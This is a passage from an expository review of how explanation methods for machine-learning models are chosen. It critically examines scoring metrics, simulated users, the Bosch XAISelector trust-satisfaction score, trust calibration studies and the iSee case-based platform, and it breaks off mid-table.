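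Later work on scanned documents found more agreement between metrics. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight datasets with 17 metrics. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with each other, as did several complexity metrics. Occlusion was the most faithful method overall, although in LATEC it was only average on images. Saifullah and colleagues also found two metrics unreliable, including the noise-based form of infidelity that AutoXAI uses. Infidelity made up more than half of the total weight in the diabetes example. The finding about infidelity may not apply to a table of patient data, but it is a good reason to check AutoXAI's ranking with another faithfulness metric.

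Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately on each of many metrics and reporting the spread of the ranks alongside the average. The spread shows how much the metrics disagree, but a user who sees that LRP Attention has ranks from 1 to 17 still has to work out which metric fits their purpose.

Another response is to combine the methods' explanations instead of choosing one. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, score several methods on faithfulness, stability and complexity, then use the scores as weights to merge the methods' feature rankings. TOPSIS and the weighted sum worked best. Merging can average out random differences between methods, but if the methods measure different quantities, as marginal and conditional Shapley values do, the merged ranking may not reflect either quantity.

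### Leaving the final choice to a person

A program can also display the scores and let the user decide. *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* (Silva, 2025) describes a Python library that does this with interactive charts. Ten participants tried it and reported that the charts gave them enough grounds to pick a method, or to pick a shortlist for a subject expert to choose from. This is only evidence of usability, since the short paper reports no comparison with people who chose without the charts.

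Silva also proposes considering the criteria in order. A method must first be faithful to the model, then robust, and finally useful to people, which the developer checks with a user study. Unlike in a weighted sum, stability cannot make up for poor faithfulness. If the minimum for faithfulness were 0.7, method B from the earlier example would be excluded, however stable it was. The developer would have to justify the minimum, just as they would a weight. Silva lists conflicts between metrics for the same quality as an unsolved problem.

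### Simulated users

Recruiting people for a user study takes time and money. Makridis, Koukos and colleagues (2025), in *VirtualXAI*, replaced them with a language model. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 life stories and selected 100 to create personas with different ages, jobs and levels of AI expertise. The personas then filled in questionnaires about explanations from four methods: SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature.

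The system stores these answers with computed scores for many datasets. When a user uploads a new dataset, it finds the most similar ones by properties such as the number of features and the share of missing values. It then recommends the type of model and the explanation method that did best on them. It also gives a bonus to methods that are common in the user's field, so its recommendations rely partly on popularity, even though a selection aid should reduce that reliance.

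Partial dependence plots got the highest ratings for interpretability in almost every field. No human users took part, although Makridis and colleagues take the ratings to mean that users find the plots intuitive. The plots describe the model as a whole, so they would not show a rejected loan applicant what counted against that application.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested how well language models can stand in for people. They adapted five earlier studies in which people had used or rated explanations, and ran them on 14 models. For four of the studies, they compared how the models and the people ranked the types of explanation, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For the fifth, they compared how willingness to follow advice fell as the advice became more demanding. The average was 0.65 across all the models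 and 0.63 for GPT-4o mini, the model behind the personas.

The scores behind that average differ widely between tasks. GPT-4o mini scored 1.00 on which explanations helped people improve a model, but only 0.29 on whether people would follow advice on getting a rejected loan approved. It scored 0.50 on two other tasks. Each of those two had three conditions to rank, so 0.50 means the model swapped two neighbouring ones, which could be enough to recommend the wrong method.

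Kenny and colleagues found that the models were most reliable when the types of explanation were very different, and less reliable when people's results were close together. SHAP and LIME both produce attribution scores, so choosing between them is hard for a simulated user. VirtualXAI's personas gave opinions about explanations, whereas some tasks in the 2026 study measured performance. The personas' ratings may help decide what to test first, but they are not evidence from practitioners. Kenny and colleagues likewise recommend using their approach alongside user studies, for example to narrow the candidates before a pilot with people.

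## Ranking by stakeholders' ratings at Bosch

*A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, unlike VirtualXAI, uses ratings of candidate explanations from real people who work with the model. It ranks methods by the satisfaction and change in trust that these people report, and uses no computed scores for faithfulness or stability. Reis and colleagues tried it at Bosch Automotive Electronics Portugal, on a model that forecasts demand for components.

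Data scientists first build the model with experts from the business. They then interview stakeholders to draw up a shortlist of explanation methods. Finally, the stakeholders rate an explanation from each method in a web application called XAISelector, which turns the ratings into one score per method.

### The forecasting model

Bosch cannot change its orders to suppliers during what it calls the frozen period. Its customers can still change theirs, so demand at the end of the period often differs from the plan. The model predicts this demand from inputs such as the planned figure, the plans of the previous four weeks and the number of customers who depend on the component. The data are 63,203 weekly records on 4,342 components. Company experts helped choose the inputs and refine the model over several rounds.

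Reis and colleagues compared six types of model. The most accurate was k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases. Its average error was 0.184% of the range of demand, against 0.205% for a random forest. They chose the random forest anyway, because they considered k-nearest neighbours explainable by nature and wanted a black box to explain. That makes sense for an experiment, and the difference in error was small, but a company with the same results would have little reason to use the random forest. Under the health-care guide by Markus and colleagues, it would choose k-nearest neighbours, the readable model.

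### Asking people what they need

Reis and colleagues used a questionnaire in their interviews from *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021), a proposal by researchers at the University of Antwerp, the insurer AXA and other institutions. The proposal also includes ID cards that describe explanation methods, including the models and data they work with, the form of their output, their speed and their stability. Its needs cards describe use cases, including the stakeholder's background, the information they want and any constraints.

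The questionnaire for completing the needs card covers much of what the decision trees cover, such as whether the stakeholder wants to understand the whole system or a specific case. It also asks how much time the stakeholder has to process the explanation, which would matter to Floryn's sales officers when they are on the phone.

Vermeire and colleagues borrowed from the fact sheets by Sokol and Flach, but removed users' needs from the description of each method. They argue that a need such as privacy is too broad to describe once for all uses. Their questionnaire has separate questions on whether an explanation may show certain features, parts of the model's logic, or other people's data. A bank that cannot show other customers' data would have to rule out retrieving similar past applicants, but could still use SHAP. A bank that cannot reveal certain features might be able to use the retrieval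 method but not SHAP.

Matching the two cards is difficult partly because stakeholders talk about their work and its constraints, while the properties of methods are mostly technical. The relationship between needs and properties is also many-to-many. Whether a sales officer can grasp an explanation quickly depends on its length, its format and whether the features make sense to a lay person. The length of an explanation affects how quickly people can read it, how much it reveals and how much of the model's reasoning it omits, so shortening it could satisfy one need and violate another.

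Vermeire and colleagues therefore leave the matching to an expert, who should document the reasoning and the drawbacks of the chosen method. This makes the choice easier to challenge than listing only "SHAP" on the Utrecht checklist, but two experts could still read the same cards and choose differently. The researchers had refined the needs card on real use cases, but had not yet tested whether the process led to suitable methods.

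At Bosch, the questionnaire did little to narrow the choice. Reis and colleagues interviewed one senior expert and identified a single requirement, that explanations should be visual. Almost any method can produce a chart, so they selected eight common ones:

| Plot | Scope | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP waterfall | One prediction | How each feature moves the prediction away from the average |
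| SHAP decision | One or more predictions | The same contributions, drawn as a line |
| SHAP summary | Whole model | The SHAP values of many cases, feature by feature |
| SHAP dependence | Whole model | How a feature's SHAP value varies with the feature |
| LIME | One prediction | Feature weights in a simple local model |
| ALE | Whole model | How the average prediction changes with a feature |
| VEC surface | Whole model | How the prediction changes with two features, in 3D |
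| VEC contour | Whole model | The same information as a contour map |

The eight plots come from four techniques, since four of them display SHAP values and two display variable effect characteristics (VEC), but the system treats each plot as a separate method. People who prefer the waterfall plot to the decision plot are therefore choosing between two charts of SHAP values. How an explanation is delivered matters, as the Utrecht researchers found, but this is a narrower choice than the one between SHAP and a counterfactual. People could not choose a counterfactual because it was not on the list.

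### From ratings to a score

Both questionnaires in XAISelector come from *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). One measures trust in the model, with items such as "I am confident in the ML model." The other measures satisfaction with the explanation, including whether it is detailed enough and useful for the person's goals. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

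People rate their trust once before seeing any explanations and again for each method. The change on an item can be anything from −4 to +4, so Reis and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

T = (trust after − trust before + 4) / 8.

Satisfaction needs no earlier rating, so its formula is

S = (satisfaction − 1) / 4.

The system averages each of these over the items in its questionnaire. It then combines them across people into the Degree of Trust-Satisfaction, or DoTS:

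DoTS = Σ e × [i × T + (1 − i) × S] / Σ e, summed over the people.

Here e is a person's expertise weight, above 0 and at most 1, and i is the importance of trust relative to satisfaction, from 0 to 1. Suppose someone's average trust rises from 3 to 3.5 and their average satisfaction is 4. Then T is 4.5/8 = 0.5625 and S is 3/4 = 0.75. If trust and satisfaction are equally important, the person's score is about 0.66.

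If trust does not change, T is 4/8 = 0.5, whether the person completely trusted or completely distrusted the model throughout. The starting point also limits T. A person who starts at 4 can rise by only one point, so their T cannot exceed 0.625, while a person who starts at 2 can reach 0.875. A company whose staff already trust their model would therefore get lower scores for equally good explanations, although Reis and colleagues describe scores as comparable between businesses.

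The earlier trust rating doesn't affect which method ranks highest, because it lowers a person's score by the same amount for every method. It is still useful for checking whether the explanations changed anyone's trust. The rescaling does affect the ranking, because one extra point of trust raises T by 1/8, while one extra point of satisfaction raises S by 1/4. With the seemingly neutral i = 0.5, a point of satisfaction counts twice as much as a point of trust. The two count equally only if i is 2/3.

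Reis and colleagues illustrate the expertise weights with three decision-makers. Two give a method full marks on both trust and satisfaction, and the third gives it zero on both.

| Weight of each supporter | Weight of the dissenter | DoTS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 1.5 = 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | (1 + 1 + 0) / 2.25 ≈ 0.89 |

With equal weights, the score would be 2/3. Weighting by experience means that one expert's objection can sharply lower the score of a method that two novices like, while one novice's objection has little effect when two experts approve. This is sensible if experience helps people recognise a bad explanation. But if the explanation is meant for novices, the score in the second case hides the objection that matters.

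(The example is also more extreme than it looks. To give a trust score of 1, a supporter must go from 1 to 5 on every item, and the dissenter must go from 5 to 1.)

### The trial

Ten people took part in the trial. Five were technical experts from Bosch, mainly data scientists, all aged 30 or under and with some knowledge of AI. The other five were academic researchers, mostly over 41 and with doctorates in areas related to supply chains. Only one participant, a researcher, reported no knowledge of AI, so the trial provides little evidence for the claim that the system suits people at any level of AI literacy.

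A data scientist presented the model's performance, and the participants rated their trust. The participants then learned how to read each plot and rated the explanations. The instruction was meant to ensure that everyone interpreted the plots correctly. Reis and colleagues report no test of whether they did, even though the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues had misread such plots. Explaining every plot beforehand could also hide a disadvantage of the harder ones, since a colleague who opens the tool later may not get this help.

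Reis and colleagues left out a trust item about the system's speed, which left seven items on trust and eight on satisfaction. The main results were as follows:

| Result | Bosch experts | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest trust scores | Waterfall, ALE, LIME | Summary, decision |
| Lowest trust score | VEC contour | VEC contour |
| Highest satisfaction | Waterfall | Decision, then waterfall |
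| Highest DoTS | Waterfall, summary, ALE | Decision, LIME, waterfall |
| Most agreement between raters | ALE | LIME |

None of the explanations raised trust by much in either group. Satisfaction scores were higher than trust scores, but partly because of the rescaling. An average satisfaction rating of 4 gives a score of 0.75, whereas trust would have to rise by two points to give the same score. The researchers' overall scores were slightly higher than the experts'.

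The two groups disagreed most about the decision plot. The researchers ranked it first for satisfaction, but the experts put it in their bottom three and preferred the waterfall plot. Since both plots display SHAP values, the disagreement seems to be about presentation. The experts also gave the summary plot low trust scores, yet it made their top three overall. Reis and colleagues found that it ranked above ALE only when satisfaction counted for more than trust, so the hidden two-to-one weighting in the formula could have affected its place.

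Reis and colleagues varied the importance of trust from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. The waterfall plot stayed first among the experts throughout, and the decision plot stayed first among the researchers. This is evidence of consistency, but only for one of the two sets of weights. The other set weighted participants by years of experience: 0.25 below three years, 0.5 for four to six, 0.75 for seven to ten, and 1 above ten. One Bosch expert had four to six years of experience and the other four had at most three. If those four each had a weight of 0.25, the fifth had a third of the group's total weight (0.5 / 1.5).

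That seems to have affected the result. The waterfall was among the plots on which the experts agreed least, and Reis and colleagues attribute its high score to positive ratings from a more experienced participant. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts close ratings as partial agreement, averaged over all pairs of raters. The experts agreed most on ALE, and its DoTS was not far below the waterfall's, so Reis and colleagues recommend it to a company that puts consensus first. The recommendation for Bosch therefore depends on how much one person's additional years of experience should count. Among the researchers, the plots with high scores also had high agreement.

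Reis and colleagues conclude that the experts preferred explanations of the whole model and the researchers preferred explanations of single predictions. They say this matches what the two groups wanted, and count the match as support for the metric. The evidence for the experts' preference is weak. Their favourite plot explains a single prediction, and although two of their top three cover the whole model, a random top three would contain about two such plots on average, because five of the eight candidates cover the whole model. The researchers' preference is clearer. Their top three were the three plots that explain single predictions, a result that would occur in only one in 56 random orderings. But each group had only five people, so either pattern could easily change with different participants.

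They also say that DoTS is valid because it reflects the participants' feedback, but this is circular because DoTS is calculated from that feedback. Showing that DoTS leads to a good choice of technique would require a separate standard, such as whether the experts using the waterfall plot could predict when the forecasts would be wrong.

### The case for measuring trust and satisfaction

Reis and colleagues have good reasons for asking people. They cite the limits of computed scores and earlier research linking trust and satisfaction to whether people adopt explanation methods. In demand planning, staff who distrust a forecast may make biased adjustments based on their own judgement. An explanation that leads them to keep a good forecast unchanged could save money. The formula is also simple enough for the participants to check, and a company could add other measures to it.

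This argument assumes that the model deserves more trust than it gets. That may well have been true at Bosch, where the random forest explained over 97% of the variation in demand. But DoTS gives a higher score for higher trust regardless of how good the model is.

Suppose a new version of the model badly overestimates demand for components with only one customer. Plot A shows the problem, and the experts' average trust falls from 4 to 2. Plot B doesn't show it, and their average trust rises from 4 to 4.5. Their satisfaction averages 4 for each plot.

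| Plot | Trust score | Satisfaction score | DoTS with equal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which reveals the fault | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B, which conceals it | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Plot B ranks first. Plot A revealed the fault, but even full marks for satisfaction would raise its score to only 0.625, which is still too low to rank first. Developers often use explanations to look for faults like this one, so the score can rank the less useful explanation higher for them.

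Hoffman and colleagues, the source of the questionnaires, warn that trust and mistrust can each be justified or unjustified, and that a measure has to detect negative states too. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) likewise say that distrust of an untrustworthy system is warranted. They had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI with another common questionnaire, and the answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale.

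The trust questionnaire at Bosch includes one item about distrust, "I am wary of the ML model." The formula for T doesn't reverse this item, so unless the software does, a method's score rises when a person becomes warier. Reversing the item would correct this, but a method would then score lower for making people wary of a bad model.

### Whether ratings can be trusted

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a company could avoid the problem with trust by setting the importance of trust to zero and ranking methods on satisfaction alone. Online participants practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group got useful explanations, such as that a move attacks the king and rook at once. Another got empty ones, such as that the move is the most advantageous, and a third got none.

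The survey found no significant difference between the groups in satisfaction, or in how well they thought the program explained its moves. But on later puzzles without help, the group given useful explanations averaged 0.129 on a score that rewards speed and few mistakes, against 0.102 for the group given empty ones. Ranking the explanations by satisfaction would therefore have given little reason to prefer the useful ones. The experiment does not support the abstract's broader claim that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied, because the group with no explanations was about as satisfied as the others.

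*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for explanations of software agents. Users rated the methods similarly, but they identified an agent's goal correctly about 20 percentage points more often with one method than with another. With the less accurate of the two, users who felt more confident were right less often.

Professional experience may not solve the problem. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used AI to help find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust in the AI was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for confidence in their own manual scoring. One participant expressed strong trust but performed poorly, which the researchers interpret as misplaced trust. A single case can't show how common this is, but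 a score like T would have counted that person's trust in favour of the explanations.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments, some of which found that even incorrect explanations increased trust, while others found that nonsensical or inaccurate ones reduced it. Trust ratings may therefore still be good enough to remove obviously bad explanations from a shortlist, but they may be less reliable for choosing among plausible ones, such as the eight plots at Bosch.

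### Scoring trust against accuracy

A better measure would compare people's trust with how well the model performs. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who each judged 15 predictions about skin lesions. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could measure how far participants' ratings were from the AI's accuracy on the cases those participants had seen.

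The same idea would reverse the ranking of the two plots in the example of the faulty forecasting model. Suppose 60% of the model's forecasts are close enough to be useful. The experts expect 65% to be useful after seeing plot A and 85% after seeing plot B. Their estimate is off by 5 percentage points with plot A and 25 with plot B, so plot A ranks higher.

An expert's average rating can match the model's accuracy even if the expert can't tell which forecasts to check. For example, an expert who gave every forecast a 60% chance of being useful would match it exactly. One of the eight items in the satisfaction questionnaire is about whether the explanation helps people judge when to trust the model, but it measures how well people think they can judge this rather than how well they actually do.

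Better calibration may also be hard to achieve. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that it improved over the 15 cases, and warnings about the AI's limitations had inconsistent effects. Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. A company like Bosch could therefore ask staff to estimate accuracy, which it can check, and probably lose little by not asking about trust.

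Trust ratings also depend on which cases people see. The set of 15 predictions participants saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings during the task, and what the researchers had told them beforehand explained a further 5.4%. Stakeholders at Bosch could likewise rate waterfall plots of two forecasts differently, so a fair comparison would need several forecasts for each type of plot.

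Bosch eventually learns the actual demand for every component, so it could run such a test on past forecasts. With 20 forecasts for each of the eight plots, each expert would make 160 judgements. If Bosch first used the existing questionnaires to cut the list to two plots, each expert would make only 40. This shortlisting would be sound only if nobody discarded a plot merely because it had lowered people's trust.

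## Reusing past choices with the iSee platform

The ratings Bosch collected apply to its own forecasting model, so another company would have to collect its own. Case-based reasoning is a way to reuse such experience. A program stores past problems with their solutions, and when given a new problem, it finds the most similar old ones and adapts their solutions.

iSee does this for explanation methods. Researchers at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, the Complutense University of Madrid, University College Cork and British Telecommunications developed it. Each case has three parts: a description of an AI system and its users, an explanation strategy (one or more methods, with rules for when to show each), and feedback from people who used the explanations. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *CBR driven Interactive Explainable AI*, describe a cycle of four steps. The platform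 retrieves similar cases, the user adapts a strategy from them, end users try it so that the user can revise it, and the platform retains the result if they were satisfied.

The "design user" enters the description. This person knows the AI system and acts on behalf of the people who will see the explanations. The main example is a neural network that detects fractures in X-rays, and its explanations have two audiences. Clinicians want to know what a result is based on and how well the model performs, while managers mostly ask about performance. iSee calls these needs "intents" and searches for a strategy for each combination of audience and intent, so the two groups can get different methods.

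### How iSee measures similarity

The search uses 13 attributes. Three describe the AI system, five describe the kind of explanation required, and five describe the users and their questions. iSee scores each attribute from 0 to 1 with one of three measures:

- **Exact match** gives 1 if the query and the past case have the same value, and 0 otherwise. Nine attributes use it.
- **Query intersection** is for attributes that can have several values, such as the users' questions. If q is the query's set of values and c is the past case's, the score is |q ∩ c| / |q|.
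- **Wu-Palmer similarity** is for the AI task and the type of model, which iSee arranges in hierarchies. In its standard form, the score is twice the depth of the closest shared category, divided by the sum of the two items' depths.

Suppose the clinicians have three questions: which features the model uses, which of them contributed to this result, and what the system is for. A past case that covers only the first question scores 1/3, while one that covers all three and ten others scores 1, because extra questions don't lower the score.

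For the third measure, suppose "AI task" is at depth 1 of the hierarchy, "classification" at depth 2, and "binary classification" and "multi-class classification" at depth 3. The last two share the parent "classification", so their similarity is (2 × 2) / (3 + 3) = 0.67.

The overall similarity is the plain average of the 13 scores. The table compares the clinicians' query with a made-up past case involving a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into several types for dermatologists.

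| Attribute | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI task | Binary and multi-class classification | 0.67 |
| Type of model | Both convolutional neural networks | 1 |
| Data type | Both images | 1 |
| Five properties of the explanation, such as local or global | All the same | 5 |
| Intent | Both transparency | 1 |
| Equipment | One of the query's two devices | 0.5 |
| Knowledge of AI | Low and medium | 0 |
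| Knowledge of the subject | Both high | 1 |
| Questions | One of the query's three | 0.33 |
| **Average** | 10.5 / 13 | **0.81** |

The users' questions have little influence on the similarity score. If the skin-lesion case answered all three, its score would rise by only 0.05, whereas a match on knowledge of AI would add 0.08. A case that answered none of the questions but matched on everything else would score 0.92. The questions should probably count for more, because they are the reason for providing an explanation. Wijekoon and colleagues note that the software can weight the attributes if that proves useful as the platform matures. Choosing the weights would involve the same difficulties as in the scoring programs.

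The plain average had a similar problem with data type. In the 2023 formula, a mismatch lowered the average by one thirteenth, so a strategy for tables could outrank one for images even for a user with image data. By 2024, iSee required an exact match on data type before it averaged the other scores.

### Why the output is a tree

Unlike the selection aids in the earlier sections, which mostly recommend a single method, iSee recommends a sequence, because people who get one explanation often have another question. For example, a clinician who sees which pixels influenced the model may want to check the model's output against similar X-rays, and then ask how often the model is wrong.

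iSee represents the sequence as a behaviour tree, a structure that game developers first used to control characters. The leaves are actions, such as running an explanation method, or conditions, such as whether the user asked a certain question. The nodes above them control the order. A *sequence* node runs its branches from left to right until one fails, and a *priority* node runs them until one succeeds. A sequence that starts with the condition "the user wants transparency" therefore fails at once for somebody who wants something else, and the program moves on to the next branch.

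A chatbot runs the tree, first asking the clinician for consent and their role, then showing an X-ray with the model's prediction. If the clinician asks about transparency, the chatbot runs integrated gradients and shows the pixels that mattered to the prediction. If the clinician wants to verify this with another method, the chatbot retrieves the most similar X-rays. For questions about performance, the chatbot follows a different branch and reports the model's accuracy, and the manager may need only that branch.

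Each question and its method form a self-contained branch, so a design user can replace one branch without rebuilding the rest. The trees are therefore easier to reuse than a script in which every step depends on the previous one.

The order of the methods can create problems, though. *iSee* (Caro-Martínez, Recio-García and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree for a model that finds defective parking sensors. One part of the tree shows Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and Anchors in turn until the user is satisfied. A user who stops at the first explanation that looks right could easily be choosing the one that agrees with what they already believed, and the tree doesn't check which of the four is most faithful.

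### Borrowing answers from several cases

A retrieved strategy that answers only one of three questions is not much use as it stands. *Failure-Driven Transformational Case Reuse of Explanation Strategies in CloodCBR* (Nkisi-Orji, Palihawadana and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to fill the gaps with branches from other cases.

Their program starts with the most similar case and compares its questions with the query's. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions that have similar meanings, even if their wording differs. The program then uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a procedure for stable matching between two groups, to pair the questions. It matches each question in the query with the case question it most resembles, unless that one has a better match. The program adds up the similarities of the pairs and divides by the number of questions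 in the query, so an unanswered question counts as zero. If the result is below a threshold, the program adds the next most similar case and matches again.

In a made-up example, the nearest case matches two of the clinicians' three questions, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6. The score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the program adds the second case, which improves the second match to 0.8 and matches the third question at 0.7. The score rises to 0.8, so the program stops and assembles a tree from the three matching branches.

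Nkisi-Orji and colleagues compared borrowing from several cases with relying on the nearest one, using 50 generated queries and randomly generated collections of 20 to 100 cases. They measured the share of a query's questions that the program matched to a case with the same intent, and borrowing from several cases did better. But no users took part, and a matching intent does not guarantee a useful answer. For example, "How accurate is the AI system?" and "How confident is the AI system with the outcome?" both express the performance intent, but the first is about the whole model and the second is about a single prediction. The researchers acknowledge that the measure may not be enough to judge a strategy's quality, and propose a study with real cases and users.

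Sometimes a borrowed method cannot run. Integrated gradients needs a model with gradients, so it would fail on a random forest. iSee's editor can replace such a method with the most similar one that works, from a library that had 67 methods in 2024. The design user can also pick a replacement or redraw the tree by hand.

### Feedback from end users

Once the tree is ready, end users try it through the chatbot and answer a questionnaire put together by the design user. The design user reads the results and revises the tree if the end users were dissatisfied. When satisfaction reaches the desired level, iSee may keep an anonymised copy of the case for others to reuse.

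Most existing questionnaires ask about one explanation, whereas an iSee user sees several in a conversation. The team therefore developed a questionnaire for the whole experience, which Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, describe. It has 18 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5, so the highest total is 90. The statements cover four dimensions:

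- learning, or whether the experience develops the person's knowledge
- utility, or whether it helps them complete their task
- fulfilment, or whether it achieves what they wanted from the explanation
- engagement, or the quality of the interaction.

The researchers started with 40 statements, 33 from earlier questionnaires and seven new ones about interaction. They merged duplicates and had 13 experts rate the remaining 32 for relevance, which left 18. They then tested these on 238 people, who saw either a good or a deliberately poor version of a chatbot for choosing university courses or a website for welfare applications. The poor versions had less varied explanations that did not fit the user's questions or knowledge.

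The good versions averaged 71 points and the poor ones 58. The difference is clear on average but less reliable for individuals. A simple classifier given a person's 18 answers identified the version they had used only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported effect size of 1.76 standard deviations is hard to reconcile with that accuracy, and the researchers' t-test implies about 0.8. Among 35 people who answered again four weeks later, the first and second total scores had a correlation of 0.76.

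XEQ can therefore detect a badly designed conversation, but the test included no unfaithful explanations, so it doesn't show whether XEQ can detect a misleading one. As with the trust score at Bosch, users also score higher on three of the statements if they have a good impression of the model: "I am confident about using the AI system", "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system", and a third on whether the information showed that the system performs well. If a clinician learned from an explanation that the fracture detector was unreliable, and so answered 1 instead of 5 on these three, the total would fall by 12 points, nearly as much as the gap between the good and poor versions. Compared with these three, XEQ has only one statement about understanding the system's reliability.

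### The 2024 evaluations

The iSee team reported two evaluations in 2024. In one, six design users tried the platform in sessions of about an hour and took an average of 25 minutes 51 seconds to build a use case. Their answers were mostly positive on 20 of the 26 items in a user experience questionnaire, but the platform scored below average for dependability, roughly whether people feel in control and can predict what it will do. All six needed prompts from the researchers.

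This is evidence that people can operate iSee with help. The average time may be misleading for a company whose staff have nobody to prompt them. No one tested whether the recommended strategies were better than the ones these design users would have chosen themselves. The researchers could have tested this by asking each user for a strategy before showing the recommendation, then giving both strategies to clinicians and counting how many of the model's errors the clinicians caught with each.

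In the other evaluation, which looked at end users, Caro-Martínez and colleagues had 20 engineers, managers and desk agents, none of them medical experts, use the fracture-detection chatbot while playing a clinician or a manager. The explanations satisfied participants in about a third of cases when they played clinicians and about a quarter when they played managers. The researchers take this as a sign that domain expertise matters. But the participants were only playing these roles, and the chatbot asked the "clinicians" more questions than the "managers", so the difference is weak evidence about real clinicians.

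Only 28% of answers about whether the explanation was detailed enough were positive, compared with 56% of answers about whether it helped the person know how to use the model. On a separate questionnaire adapted from XEQ, the same people rated the overall experience positively on all four dimensions. They may have liked the chatbot more than the explanations, in which case a high XEQ score would be a poor reason to reuse a strategy.

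The most interesting finding is that integrated gradients got mixed ratings when it came first but entirely positive ones when it came second. Caro-Martínez and colleagues conclude that a method's usefulness depends on its place in the sequence. That would be a good reason to recommend trees over single methods, because a ranking of single methods could not capture the effect of order. However, the percentages for the question about detail are consistent with a total of only 18 answers, including just one for integrated gradients in second place, so there is very little evidence for the effect, though it may exist.

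There appears to be no published evaluation of iSee since then, and no public count of the cases companies have added. Wijekoon and colleagues planned to administer XEQ to more than 100 real systems as a benchmark, which would at least show a typical score.

### Similar is not the same as successful

The published formula ranks past cases by how closely they resemble the query. It leaves out user feedback, even though every complete case contains some. iSee would therefore rank a case with a similarity of 0.85 whose users rated the explanations 3 out of 7 above one with a similarity of 0.80 and a rating of 6.

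An earlier prototype from the same project did use the ratings. For *Using Case-based Reasoning for Capturing Expert Knowledge on Explanation Methods* (2022), Darias, Caro-Martínez and colleagues asked 30 people to rate explanations in ten scenarios, such as predicting cervical cancer or apartment prices, which gave 746 cases. The prototype first removes methods that could not work for the query. For each remaining method, it finds the most similar cases and averages their ratings, then ranks the methods by that average. If each method had only one case, it would rank the method with the rating of 6 first. *Case-based Selection of Explanation Methods for Neural Network Image Classifiers* (Parejas-Llanovarced, Caro-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) also bases the choice on people's judgements of quality.

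Copying the prototype directly has drawbacks. iSee is meant to retain only cases that satisfied their users, so the worst ones should never enter the collection. Ratings from different companies may come from different questionnaires, which would make them hard to compare. The ratings also measure satisfaction, which has the same limits here as at Bosch. Ranking by recorded success would work better if the record included results such as the number of errors clinicians caught.

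iSee is also limited by the source of its cases. In 2023 it had 12, selected from 50 published papers because they proposed a reusable strategy and had tested it with users. Each strategy used a single method. The user tests give iSee's recommendations a better foundation than habit, but published studies tend to use well-known methods, and practitioners already choose methods partly for their popularity. iSee could therefore end up recommending methods because they are common.

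Suppose eight of 12 cases used SHAP and four used counterfactuals, and all 12 were about equally similar to a query. If iSee showed three of them at random, there would be about a 25% chance (56 of the 220 possible combinations) that all three used SHAP and the design user saw no alternative. If the design user then chose SHAP and the end users were satisfied, SHAP's share of the collection would grow to nine cases out of 13, even though nobody had compared it with counterfactuals.

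The library of 67 methods partly guards against repeating past choices, because a design user can pick a method that no case contains. Automatic replacement helps less, because it looks for the method most similar to the old one. A new kind of explanation would be in the library, but no recommended strategy would include it until someone tried it without a past case to follow.

iSee could reduce the risk by sometimes suggesting a less common method alongside the nearest match. It could also keep the strategies that disappointed people. CHEF, a recipe-planning program from 1986 that Wijekoon and colleagues cite as a forerunner, stored the outcomes of its past attempts to avoid repeating bad adaptations. A design user would benefit from knowing that clinicians at another hospital had already tried a method and found it useless.

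## Language models that pick the method from a user's question

With iSee, a design user has to list the audience's questions in advance. A language model could instead read each question when someone asks it and run a method that answers it. Vlases and Morrison (2026) make a philosophical case for this in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, using a series of premises and conclusions.

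### The selection problem

They argue that different explanation techniques may answer different questions about a model M, a function that turns an input x into an output y. A user's uncertainty at a given moment is specific, so only some of the available techniques can resolve it.

The next premises concern the interface. People express uncertainty in ordinary language, but a conventional interface requires a choice of technique, such as a click on a tab labelled "SHAP". The user therefore has to translate a question into a technique. (If a developer made the choice beforehand, the developer did the translating.)

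The last premise is that nobody can assume users have the skill to translate reliably. Vlases and Morrison conclude that users will sometimes choose a technique that cannot help them. They call this the selection problem and write it as

ê ∉ E*(ω),

where ∉ means "is not in". The table applies the symbols to a rejected loan applicant.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ω = (x, y, φ) | The user's state of uncertainty | The next three rows together |
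| x | The model's input | The application |
| y | The model's output | A refusal |
| φ | What the user does not understand, and why they want to know | What to change before reapplying |
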